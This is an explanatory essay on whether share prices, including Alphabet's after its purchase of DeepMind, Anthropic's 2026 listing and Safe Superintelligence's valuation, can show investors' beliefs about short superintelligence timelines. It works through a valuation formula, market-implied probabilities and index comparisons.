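# Whether stock market prices can refute short AI timelines

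## The argument and the market terms it uses

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that does all economically relevant tasks better than humans. Nobody has built it, and people who study the question disagree by decades about when someone will. The view that it has a substantial chance of arriving within about ten years is usually called "short timelines". Most objections to this view concern the technology, but one comes from finance. A company that built superintelligence could earn enormous profits, so if investors thought it had a fair chance of arriving soon, they would already pay enormous prices for shares in the companies trying to build it. According to this argument, share prices are not that high, and investors' doubt should count against short timelines because they have their own money at stake.

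Tobias Baumann (2018) set out the argument in *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, a short post on s-risks.org, his website about reducing future suffering. The site's list of his posts dates it to July 11, 2018. It looks older because it uses figures for world output that Wikipedia's *Gross world product* attributes to the CIA's World Factbook for 2014.

He was answering claims then common among rationalists (a largely online community devoted to better reasoning) and effective altruists (a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources). One example from the same year is *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, a write-up of conversations. Over two years, its author had gone from expecting advanced AI in 25 to 100 years to finding ten years plausible. AI researchers expected it later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed experts,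 who on average gave a 10% chance that within 20 years machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that they could within 122 years.

Forecasts still differ widely. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 as its users' date for the first general AI system. In a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since the Institute's is demanding. Neither date is for superintelligence.

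### Shares, indices and efficient markets

A share is part of the ownership of a company, and it entitles its holder to part of any dividends, the payments the company makes to its owners. A young or fast-growing company may pay no dividends for years, but people still buy its shares because they expect dividends later or expect to sell the shares to someone who does. The price therefore depends on expectations about the future. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, gives the textbook formulation that the price of a share in Alphabet, Google's parent company, reflects the present discounted value of Alphabet's future dividends.

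"Discounted" means marked down for the wait. If investors mark down future money at 5% a year (their discount rate), a payment of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. If the payment has only a one-in-ten chance of arriving, it is worth about $6, before any extra markdown for the risk. A small chance of a very large profit therefore has some value now, so the possibility of superintelligence can affect a share price even if investors aren't convinced it is coming. The argument from share prices depends on that effect being large enough to see. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and this is what people mean when they say a company is "worth" so many billions.

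An observer can learn little from a rising share price alone, since most shares tend to rise and fall together with the economy and interest rates. Investors therefore compare a share with an index, an average of the prices of a fixed list of shares, usually with more weight on larger companies. Baumann used the Nasdaq-100, which covers a hundred large companies listed on the American Nasdaq exchange, many of them in technology. Outperformance is the return on a share minus the return on a stated index over the same dates. A share that gains 12% in a year when the index gains 9% has outperformed by three percentage points.

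The argument also relies on the efficient market hypothesis to treat prices as evidence about the world. According to this hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information, so no one can reliably profit from it. Suppose a share sells for $100 and an analyst works out from public documents that it is worth $150. She buys, and so do others who have done the same work, which pushes the price up until the share is no longer underpriced. Traders who are right grow richer and attract other people's money to manage, while those who are wrong lose money and influence. Prices can therefore reflect information that the typical investor doesn't know, as long as some well-funded people have looked into it and stand to gain by acting.

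Economists distinguish versions of the efficient-market hypothesis by the kind of information that prices are supposed to reflect. Baumann needs only the version about public information, called the semi-strong form, because proponents of short timelines made their case in public blog posts. Under the hypothesis, a price can still turn out badly wrong, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from what people knew at the time. If superintelligence arrived in 2028, that alone would not prove that share prices in 2018 had been inefficient.

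### From share prices to a verdict on AI

Baumann uses H for the hypothesis that there is a "non-negligible chance (say, 10%)" of superintelligent AGI within the next ten years. If H is true, he reasons, anyone who knows it should want to own the leading AI companies. Superintelligent AI could do every economically relevant task better than people can, so the value it created would be a large fraction of world output. He puts that output at $78.28 trillion at market exchange rates, or $107.5 trillion after adjusting for price differences between countries, and calls the estimate conservative because the economy will grow. If only 5% of the value created went to the company that developed the AI, that company would be worth ten or a hundred times as much as any existing one.

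He then looks at the share price of Alphabet, the natural candidate in 2018 because it had owned the AI laboratory DeepMind since 2014. The shares had done about as well as the Nasdaq-100 since the purchase, and they had barely moved when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a win that some people took as evidence for H. He infers that "the implied market opinion is to confidently reject H."

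A market's "opinion" is shorthand for the beliefs investors would need to hold for the observed prices to make sense to them. The post's summary of the argument opens with the premise that superintelligence, if it happens soon, would have major impacts on stock prices. This leaves a gap, because prices in 2018 can respond only to what investors expect in 2018, not to an event in 2028. The premise must instead be that if investors gave superintelligence a 10% chance, shares in AI developers would cost far more than they do. Together with the observed prices, this yields a conclusion about what investors think. Drawing a conclusion about AI itself from what investors think also requires the efficient market hypothesis. Someone can therefore resist the argument by denying that the prices reveal what investors expect about superintelligence, or by granting that they do and denying that investors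 know much about it.

H is itself a statement of probability, which complicates what it means to "reject" it. A person who believes H gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within the ten years, or about 1% in any single year if the chance is spread evenly, so she thinks it probably won't arrive in that time. An investor who put the ten-year chance at 3% would disagree with H but would still take superintelligence seriously enough to factor it into prices. Showing that investors consider superintelligence unlikely would therefore not be enough to reject H, since believers in H consider it unlikely too. Prices would have to distinguish a probability of 10% from one of 3% or 1%, which requires a much more precise reading than the phrase "confidently reject" suggests.

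The argument also depends on what counts as superintelligence. In an October 2018 follow-up, *Thoughts on short timelines*, Baumann argued against a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, where AGI meant AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. He preferred a definition based on autonomous machines contributing at least half of the global economy, but did not think the choice mattered much for his purposes. David Manheim, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought such choices mattered a great deal, and listed five different questions that people might be answering when they give a timeline. He could see good arguments for 10% in ten years if the question was when all AI systems together could do more than any one person. He suspected that when most AI experts said 50 years, they meant something else, such as a single AI surpassing the best human performance in every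 field. The economic definitions are the relevant ones for an argument from share prices, because a company's shareholders earn nothing from AI abilities that nobody pays for.

### The two objections and the choice that remains

Baumann considers two ways a believer in H might answer him. One is that the profits will not reach the company. A government could take the technology over, or regulation could stop the developer from keeping much of the gain, in which case Alphabet's shares should not outperform even if H is true. He replies that this lowers the expected value "by a bit, but not by orders of magnitude", because nobody can be confident that it will happen, and the share price has to average over plausible futures in which the developer becomes extremely rich and others in which it does not. The arithmetic supports him in the case of expropriation. An even chance of it would only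 halve the expected profit, and cutting the expected profit by a factor of a hundred would take 99% certainty that shareholders get nothing. But competition between developers could hold profits down in nearly every future, leaving few highly profitable outcomes to raise the average.

The believer might instead say that prices already include H, and that AI companies outperform as strongly as one should expect. Baumann concedes that the price of a single company is not conclusive, but says he did not collect more data because it seemed obvious to him that the market had not priced H in. If investors generally believed H, he argues, it would come up in every stock market broadcast. This is the weakest part of the post because it relies on an impression of the news instead of on prices. It also tests whether belief in H is the consensus, although a price can move well before a consensus forms.

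He calls the two objections mutually exclusive, since one is a reason to expect no outperformance and the other is that outperformance has occurred. That is true of their extreme forms, but milder forms are compatible. If shareholders can expect to keep only a small part of the gains, H implies only a modest rise in the price, which is much harder to rule out by glancing at a chart.

Readers of the post added another objection, which one of them labelled argument C. If AI improves very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it, everyone will end up about equally well or badly off regardless of how many Alphabet shares they hold, so there is no point in buying any. Baumann agreed that this was a possible line of argument, but answered that the consequences would be so tremendous that the market would react strongly in some way if investors believed in them. He did not say which prices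 would move or in what direction.

Setting the objections aside leaves two responses, either that the market is inefficient about the future of AI or that its prices are evidence, perhaps strong evidence, against H. People with short timelines often explain the general lack of alarm by "civilisational inadequacy", the idea that society's institutions miss important things because nobody inside them gains by noticing. Baumann answers that financial markets are the standard example of an institution without this defect, because anyone who notices a mistake can get rich from it.

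He allows for one well-known exception. To bet against a share, a trader has to sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. This is often costly, so a share can stay overpriced even when informed people know that it is. But H implies that AI shares are underpriced, and traders can correct that simply by buying them. He therefore sees no strong reason to expect inefficiency on this question, and he counts the prices as evidence against H. He thought the transition to advanced AI would probably be gradual and spread across many actors, and would take decades or centuries.

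Others have also inferred AI timelines from share prices. Chow and colleagues cite the AI forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Matthew Barnett, along with a Reddit discussion, to warn against the practice, which they consider futile. Someone whose tweet is linked in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* replied under the piece that the tweet was about semiconductor companies, not the whole stock market. The commenter argued that chipmakers would quite plausibly be more profitable than the average investment once investors began to expect imminent transformative growth.

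The warning is an appendix to a longer essay of January 2023, *AGI and the EMH* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis), in which Chow and colleagues make a similar argument from interest rates. Like Baumann, they conclude that either transformative AI (AI that changes economic growth at least as much as the industrial revolution did) is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating it. Some investors have bet that markets are underestimating it. *Progress Toward an AI Stock Bubble* (2026), written by an investor, argues that AI shares were clearly undervalued until March 2026, while a minority who had grasped the significance of AI quietly bought them.

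## From a probability of superintelligence to a share price

In *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, Baumann wrote that H "would multiply the value of AI companies", but did not calculate by how much. He gave a probability, a share of the gains and a figure for world output. The effect on a share price also depends on which company wins, how long shareholders wait for the money and how much investors will pay per dollar of profit. With estimates for all of these, anyone can calculate the effect and check his claim.

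### The pricing formula

Part of a company's market value would exist even if everyone knew superintelligence to be impossible. Alphabet earns money from advertising, for instance, and an AI company can sell coding tools for years without building anything that outperforms people at every job. The rest is the superintelligence premium, the part that comes from the chance that the company profits from superintelligence. A simple estimate of the premium multiplies six terms:

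premium = p × q × s × Y × m × d

- **p** is the probability that superintelligence arrives within a stated window. Under H it is 10% within ten years.
- **q** is the probability that this company is the one to profit, given that superintelligence arrives.
- **s** is the capture share, the fraction of the economic gains that reaches the winning company's shareholders as profit. Baumann's example was 5%.
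- **Y** is yearly world output, which stands in for the yearly gains.
- **m** is what the winning company is worth, at the time of arrival, per dollar of its yearly profit.
- **d** is the discount factor, the value today of one dollar on the day superintelligence arrives.

We can estimate the last two terms using ordinary finance. An investor who discounts future money at 8% a year and expects a profit to grow by 3% a year forever will pay 1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = 20 dollars for each dollar of next year's profit, so m = 20 is reasonable for a large, steady company. At the same 8%, a ten-year wait gives d = 1 ÷ 1.08¹⁰, or about 0.46. Both values could be badly wrong for a world with superintelligence, because interest rates might be very different and money might matter less to the people who have it.

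The terms do not have to be independent, because q is conditional on superintelligence having arrived and s is conditional on the company having won. Someone who thinks an early arrival would favour today's leading developers can use a higher q for a short window than for a long one. The formula is simplified in that it has a single winner and a single arrival date, but it is detailed enough to show which inputs matter.

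### What H implied for Alphabet in 2018

Five per cent of $78.28 trillion is $3.9 trillion of profit a year. With m = 20, a company earning that much would be worth $78 trillion, about a hundred times Alphabet's market value of roughly $0.8 trillion in July 2018. Baumann's phrase "orders of magnitude" is therefore right for a company that has already built superintelligence and kept 5% of the gains. But a buyer of Alphabet shares in 2018 was paying for a 10% chance of owning part of such a company ten years later. Multiplying $78 trillion by 10% gives $7.8 trillion, and discounting that over ten years gives about $3.6 trillion.

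This is still more than four times Alphabet's market value at the time. If investors had believed H and been sure that Alphabet would win, they would have paid about five times the actual price, and Baumann would have been right that nobody needed to gather more data.

But nobody could be sure that Alphabet would win. Other companies had AI laboratories, and the winner might not exist yet. Anthropic, now one of the leading developers, was founded in 2021. Suppose instead that investors gave Alphabet a one-in-five chance of winning, and that in half of the cases where it won, its shareholders got nothing because a government took over the technology, rivals competed away the profits or the outcome was a catastrophe. The table shows how the premium changes as each assumption is added.

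| Assumptions | Premium | As a multiple of Alphabet's market value |
|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, Alphabet certain to win (q = 1) | $3.6 trillion | 4.5 |
| One chance in five of winning (q = 0.2) | $0.73 trillion | 0.9 |
| Also, shareholders get nothing in half of those cases | $0.36 trillion | 0.45 |
| Also, p = 3% instead of 10% | $0.11 trillion | 0.14 |

Neither of the two changes to Baumann's figures is extreme, but together they divide the premium by ten. H then raises Alphabet's value by a little less than half, which is a large increase but not enough to "multiply" it. On these assumptions, a believer in H and an investor who puts the chance at 3% differ in their valuations of Alphabet by about $0.25 trillion, or roughly 30% of its price. Shares in large companies often move that much within a year for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

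Other reasonable changes push the premium up again. Discounting by a full ten years assumes that superintelligence arrives at the end of the window. If it is equally likely to arrive in any of the ten years, and world output grows by 3% a year in the meantime, the premium rises from $0.36 trillion to about $0.6 trillion. If buyers also expect the winner's profit to grow by 6% a year instead of 3%, m rises from 20 to 50 and the premium reaches $1.5 trillion. So someone who believes H could defend a premium of less than half of Alphabet's market value or nearly twice it, without changing p.

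### Running the formula backwards

To get from a price to a probability, the observer divides the premium by everything else:

p = premium ÷ (q × s × Y × m × d)

The result is a market-implied probability. It equals the probability investors believe only if they assume the same values for the other inputs. The price does not show whether they do, because it determines only the product of the six terms.

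Suppose we knew that $0.36 trillion of Alphabet's value in 2018 was superintelligence premium. Investors who gave Alphabet a 20% chance of winning and expected it to keep 2.5% of the gains on average would have to believe p = 10%. Investors who were certain that Alphabet would win and keep 5% would have to believe p = 1%. Investors who gave it a 5% chance of winning and expected it to keep 2.5% on average would have to believe p = 40%. All three groups would pay the same price for a share, even though their probabilities of superintelligence within ten years range from 1% to 40%.

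The premium also has to be estimated before it can be divided by anything. A share price reflects the value of the whole company, so an observer must estimate what the ordinary business is worth and subtract it. Alphabet's advertising profits are so large that a small percentage error in that estimate could exceed the premium. A company that only develops frontier AI should be a better test, but none was listed on a stock exchange until November 2026.

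### Anthropic's price after its listing

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had listed in June, but it also has rocket and satellite businesses. The final size of Anthropic's offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company (Anthropic 2026). Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares at the same price to seven technology companies.

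The price then moved a great deal. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17 (The Paypers, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 on November 25, then climbed to a record $122.18 by December 3, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A German stock-market report, *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026), gives a December 4 close of $126.00.

Newspapers converted these prices into very different market values, often on the same day, because they counted the shares differently. One count includes only the shares already issued, about 13 billion. The fully diluted count also includes shares promised to employees and others, for a total of about 18 billion. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, financial data services report the smaller figure, while much of the press coverage used the larger one. The Tech Portal gives both values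 at the offer price, and The Paypers gives both at the first close. The fully diluted value for December is calculated from the same share count.

| | Share price | Issued shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, November 18 | $83.00 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Close, December 4 | $126.00 | $1.66 trillion | about $2.3 trillion |

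The formula should use the fully diluted value, because any profit from superintelligence would eventually be divided among all the shares included in that value.

World output has grown since Baumann wrote, reaching $118 trillion last year according to a World Bank figure cited in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. With Baumann's other inputs, if a company is certain to win, the premium under H is about $5.5 trillion, more than twice Anthropic's value in early December. If the company has a one-in-five chance of winning, and shareholders get nothing in half of the cases where it wins, the premium is about $0.55 trillion, or $30 a share.

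Allowing for worlds in which shareholders get nothing seems reasonable for Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

Someone who believes H and accepts those inputs would expect a superintelligence premium of $30, about a quarter of the December price. The price could easily include a premium that large. But between November 25 and December 4 the shares rose $52 from their lowest point, far more than the whole premium, so nobody could have told from the chart if the $30 had been missing in November or had appeared in December.

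### How much of the value revenue can explain

The natural way to isolate the premium is to value Anthropic as an ordinary company and subtract that value from its market price. The data for this valuation became public on October 26 in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.58 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The Tech Portal reports another $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net losses were much larger, at $104 billion over nine months, but they came mostly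 from a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes.

Investors' valuations of Anthropic have roughly kept pace with its revenue. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) reports that its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, a factor of 15.7. Over about the same period, its half-yearly revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion, a factor of nearly 14, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. Revenue growth at a constant multiple of sales would therefore explain most of the rise in value, without any change in anyone's AI timelines.

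The people who set the offer price also worked from revenue. They used a forecast of $190-200 billion for 2028, according to Euronext's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. Outlook Business reports that young software companies are commonly valued on revenue, but less often on revenue two years ahead, and attributes the choice to Anthropic's fast growth and heavy spending. At the offer price, buyers paid a little under eight dollars for each dollar of forecast revenue.

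Their estimates also moved with ordinary financial news. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers put a fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October. They cut this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4% on November 5. Neither event was news about when superintelligence might arrive, yet together they lowered the estimate by about $0.7 trillion, more than the $0.55 trillion that H adds.

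Analysts reach similar values without mentioning superintelligence. Khan (2026), in *Why Morningstar Thinks Anthropic Is Worth $1.7 Trillion*, expects Anthropic's revenue to grow 47% a year for five years. He expects existing customers to give Claude more of their work. Nearly half of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue) are not yet active customers, and Amazon and Google resell the models through their cloud services. For Fortune 500 companies that spend over $100,000 a year on Anthropic's models, that is still less than 0.1% of their total expenses.

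Morningstar's *Anthropic IPO* puts the resulting revenue at almost $360 billion in 2031. If Anthropic kept 30% of that as profit, it would earn roughly $108 billion a year. At 20 times profit, it would be worth about $2.2 trillion in 2031. Discounted for five years at 8%, that is about $1.5 trillion today, the same as the fully diluted value at the offer price.

A 30% margin is generous for a company that has just reported an operating loss and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Half that margin would halve the estimated value. On the other hand, a company still growing quickly in 2031 would sell for more than 20 times its profit. At 31 times, the same forecast would support the December value of $2.3 trillion.

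None of this comes close to the scenario in Baumann's argument, where annual profit is 5% of current world output. That is $5.9 trillion, about 55 times the $108 billion. Even in Khan's optimistic case, Anthropic only takes a larger share of what companies already spend on software and IT services, and its revenue grows by a little over 60% a year.

The value left for superintelligence depends on which of Morningstar's estimates the observer subtracts. Morningstar values the shares at $92 in its base case, $188 in its optimistic case and $25 in its pessimistic case. The table gives the market-implied probability of superintelligence within ten years after each estimate is subtracted from the fully diluted value of $2.3 trillion on December 4, under different assumptions about q and s.

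| Value of the ordinary business | Premium left over | p if q = 1, s = 5% | p if q = 0.2, s = 5% | p if q = 0.2, s = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.3 trillion | 4% | 21% | 42% |
| $0.5 trillion (pessimistic case) | $1.8 trillion | 3% | 16% | 33% |
| $1.7 trillion (base case) | $0.6 trillion | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| $3.4 trillion (optimistic case) | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same closing price therefore fits both a probability of zero and a probability above 40%, without favouring either. Starting from the same base case, an observer can use the right-hand column to confirm H or set q = 1 to reject it, depending on which conclusion they want.

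Another problem with the subtraction is that the ordinary business and the superintelligence premium overlap. Morningstar's list of Anthropic's advantages includes its growing ability to use its own models to improve the next ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and reads the filing as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If superintelligence were ten years away, the years before it would probably bring very capable AI products and very fast revenue growth. An investor with short timelines would then write a forecast much like Khan's for 2031, and subtracting that forecast would remove part of the evidence for her view.

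Anthropic gave investors grounds for both readings, so a buyer could pay $126 with either in mind. Mint reports that the prospectus in effect put the company's market at $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of all work done by knowledge workers worldwide in 2025. That is a third of world output, similar to the "large fraction" in Baumann's argument. Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus, as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates".

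### Safe Superintelligence and the other developers

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has almost no ordinary business to complicate its valuation. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company would release no product until it had developed superintelligence. Investors valued it at $30 billion in 2025, when it had about 20 employees, up from $5 billion in September 2024. In July 2026, Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* still put its value at about $32 billion, although it had no product and had given no public demonstration.

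If that $32 billion is all superintelligence premium, we can solve the formula for p × q without subtracting anything first. With an average capture share of 2.5% and the other inputs unchanged, the price implies that p × q is about 0.12%, or one chance in 850 that superintelligence arrives within ten years and this company is the one to profit. To justify the price, someone who accepts H, with p = 10%, needs to give the company only a 1.2% chance of winning, while someone who thinks p is 1% has to give it a 12% chance, which is a lot for a company of 20 people competing with the largest firms in the world. The price is easier to explain if the investors had fairly short timelines, and in this respect it is better evidence about investors' beliefs than Anthropic's price is.

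The valuation is evidence about the beliefs of very few people, though. Safe Superintelligence is a private company, so it negotiated its price with a handful of investors who wanted to own it. A sceptic who considered $32 billion absurd could not sell the shares short. Investors in private companies also usually receive preferred shares. If the company is sold, they get their money back before other owners get anything, so paying a high price is less risky than it looks. A larger company might buy the firm just to employ Sutskever and his team.

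A stake in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) may also be becoming a less pure bet on superintelligence. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised $7 billion in total and might be about to launch a product. Part of the new money came from Nvidia, the chipmaker, in a deal whose size the companies did not disclose. Exame reports that Nvidia agreed only after "rare access" to SSI's secret research. An investor who has seen the research knows more than an ordinary shareholder, so its investment is better evidence. But Nvidia also sells the chips, and Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI plans to use the investment to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia could profit from that expansion even if superintelligence never arrives.

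Looking at all developers together also removes the need to guess which company will win. The companies' chances of being the one to profit cannot add up to more than 100%, so their combined premiums should be at most p × s × Y × m × d. Under H, with an average capture share of 2.5%, that limit is about $2.7 trillion at today's world output.

OpenAI raised money in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* put SpaceX at close to $1.95 trillion, down from $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading. With Anthropic at $2.3 trillion and Safe Superintelligence at $0.03 trillion, these developers are worth about $5.5 trillion. If they were the only candidates, half of that would have to be superintelligence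 premium under H. The required share falls once some of the probability goes to Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers.

By the same calculation, the 2018 prices seem to count somewhat more against H than Alphabet's figures alone do. At that year's world output, the combined premium under H would have been about $1.8 trillion, more than twice the value of Alphabet. But that premium would have been spread over every company that might win, including private companies and companies that did not exist yet, whose shares investors could not have bought on the Nasdaq.

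Adding up the companies' valuations does not separate the premium from the value of their ordinary business. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, which makes the company worth 25 times its revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion in October, so its value was about 18 times revenue at the offer price and 28 times in early December. Investors seem to be paying similar prices for a dollar of AI sales at both companies. That could be because sales drive the valuations, or because investors use current sales to guess who will build superintelligence.

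### Bubbles

These calculations all assume that someone has worked out what the shares are worth. In a bubble, people buy mainly because they expect others to pay more later, and the price can rise far above what future profits would support. A high price would then be weak evidence about superintelligence or sales of coding tools.

Several features of Anthropic's listing fit this explanation. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm IPOX who thought some buyers may not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own a leading AI company. Index funds buy whatever is in their index at any price. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on December 21, and one firm estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Critics of the wider AI boom also point to circular financing, in which companies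 invest in their own customers. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares include chipmakers and cloud providers that stand to gain from its spending on computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut* reports that $10 billion of this came from Nvidia.

ION Analytics' *Anthropic's record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) makes a sceptical case on business grounds. It argues that the $2 trillion valuation then under discussion depended on growing enthusiasm, and that free open-source models, a price war and finance chiefs who doubt the return on their AI spending could all wreck the revenue forecasts. These are reasons for a low share price, but they don't affect when superintelligence will arrive. A price war could even result from many developers making rapid progress at once.

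The evidence for a bubble is inconclusive. Demand for the shares was nearly seven times the supply, but Anthropic's revenue has grown as fast as its valuation, and Morningstar considered the shares undervalued at the $70 to $78 first proposed. At $126, they cost 37% more than Morningstar's base-case valuation and a third less than its optimistic one. Analysts disagree so widely about an ordinary software business that the price could reflect a bubble, a superintelligence premium, or neither.

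The market has also had little chance to correct an excessive price. The public bought only about 6% of the company, counting all promised shares, and most of the earlier owners cannot sell for up to 180 days. With so few shares for sale, the most enthusiastic buyers can set the price. The Tech Portal reports that about 3.6 billion more shares can come onto the market within the 180 days, three times as many as the public bought. Shortly before the listing, FutureSearch forecast Anthropic's value 90 days afterwards, counting issued shares only. Its central estimate was $1.16 trillion, with an 80% chance of a value between $0.8 trillion and $1.7 trillion, and it gave sales by earlier owners as one reason to expect a limited rise. If those owners sell and the price drops, any probability of superintelligence inferred from the price will drop too, even if no investor has changed her mind.

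## What comparisons with stock indices show

Baumann compared returns instead of values, so he didn't have to separate Alphabet's superintelligence premium from the value of its advertising business. In *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?* he reports that Alphabet's shares and the Nasdaq-100 had both roughly doubled since the beginning of 2014, and that during AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, Alphabet rose by roughly 4% and the Nasdaq by 2%. He would have expected a far bigger reaction if H were true or if AlphaGo's victory were evidence for it.

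### Alphabet after the purchase of DeepMind

Price data support the first comparison. From the end of 2013 to the end of 2017, Alphabet returned 88% and a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 returned 85%, according to yearly figures from Total Real Returns (2026), a website that tracks investments with dividends reinvested. The fund is a good stand-in for the index, since its yearly returns from 2015 to 2023 were within half a percentage point of the official ones (Nasdaq, 2024). Both investments rose further in the first half of 2018, so "roughly doubled" was fair when Baumann wrote it.

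The yearly returns were much less alike. Alphabet trailed the fund by 25 points in 2014 and beat it by 37 points in 2015. From 2014 to 2025, the yearly gap between them had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of about 23 points. Gaps in different years partly cancel, so the typical total gap grows with the square root of the number of years. Over the four and a half years that Baumann considered, ordinary company news could easily have left Alphabet 50 points ahead of or behind the index.

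That is about the size of the effect Baumann was looking for, if we use the cautious assumptions. Alphabet then has one chance in five of winning, shareholders get nothing in half of the cases where it wins, and H adds about 45% to its value. If investors had ignored superintelligence in 2014 and accepted H by 2018, a few bad years in advertising could have cancelled the whole gain. On Baumann's own figures, with Alphabet certain to win, belief in H would have multiplied the price by about five, and no plausible run of bad luck would have hidden an increase that large.

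### Why a return does not reveal a belief

The comparison has a more basic problem, which better data would not solve. A share outperforms when investors become more optimistic about it. If they were already optimistic at the start, the starting price reflected that, and the later return is ordinary.

An imaginary AI company has an ordinary business worth $300 billion in 2014. Investors will pay another $100 billion for the chance of superintelligence if they put its ten-year probability, p, at 10%, and another $50 billion if they put it at 5%. By 2018, the index, the value of the ordinary business, and the amount investors will pay for each percentage point of p have all doubled.

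| Investors' p in 2014 | Investors' p in 2018 | Value in 2014 | Value in 2018 | Return | Outperformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $300 billion | $600 billion | 100% | none |
| 10% | 10% | $400 billion | $800 billion | 100% | none |
| 1% | 10% | $310 billion | $800 billion | 158% | +58 points |
| 10% | 5% | $400 billion | $700 billion | 75% | −25 points |

The shares give the same return whether the investors setting the price dismiss superintelligence or have believed H all along, so someone who sees only that the shares doubled along with the index can't tell which is the case. And if investors lower p from 10% to 5%, the shares do badly even though their buyers still take superintelligence seriously. This is because returns reflect changes in investors' beliefs. The price level does depend on the beliefs themselves, but inferring them from it requires valuing the ordinary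 business, which Baumann's comparison was supposed to avoid.

If investors steadily believed H, AI shares should even fall slightly behind other shares until superintelligence arrives, because most of the expected return on the superintelligence premium comes from a small chance of a huge payoff. Suppose investors always put the chance of superintelligence in the next ten years at 10% and discount future money at 8% a year, while world output grows by 3% a year. In a year without superintelligence, the premium then grows by only 3%, while other shares return 8%. A company whose premium is a quarter of its share price would therefore trail the index by a little over one percentage point that year.

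Baumann could repair the argument by adding a premise about 2014. If investors gave superintelligence almost no chance then, and the shares have done nothing unusual since, they probably still gave it little chance in 2018. The premise is plausible. DeepMind was the best-known company trying to build AGI, yet Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, less than 0.2% of Google's market value. With an average capture share of 2.5% and the other inputs used for Alphabet, that price implies about a 1 in 28,000 chance both that superintelligence would arrive within ten years and that DeepMind would be the company to profit. But this evidence comes from the level of a price, and it supports Baumann's conclusion more strongly than the link between Alphabet and the Nasdaq-100 does.

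### The week of AlphaGo's victory

The AlphaGo comparison is better designed because it covers a short period with one important piece of news. Economists call this kind of test an event study. They subtract an index's return from a share's return over the days when the news came out, which removes the effect of whatever moved the whole market. Then they compare the difference with the differences in weeks without special news. If differences of that size are common in those weeks, the news may have had no effect.

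AlphaGo won the match four games to one between March 9 and 15, 2016, about a week of trading. Yearly returns can't confirm how Alphabet's shares moved that week. In 2016, Alphabet returned 2% and the Nasdaq-100 fund 7%, so any gain from the match was not enough to put Alphabet ahead for the year.

If Baumann's figures are right, Alphabet beat the index by two points. A standard deviation of 23 points a year corresponds to about three points a week, if the weekly gaps are independent. Alphabet would therefore beat or trail the index by at least two points in roughly half of all weeks. The gap would have needed to be about six points to stand out from chance, so it is not evidence either way about whether investors reacted to AlphaGo.

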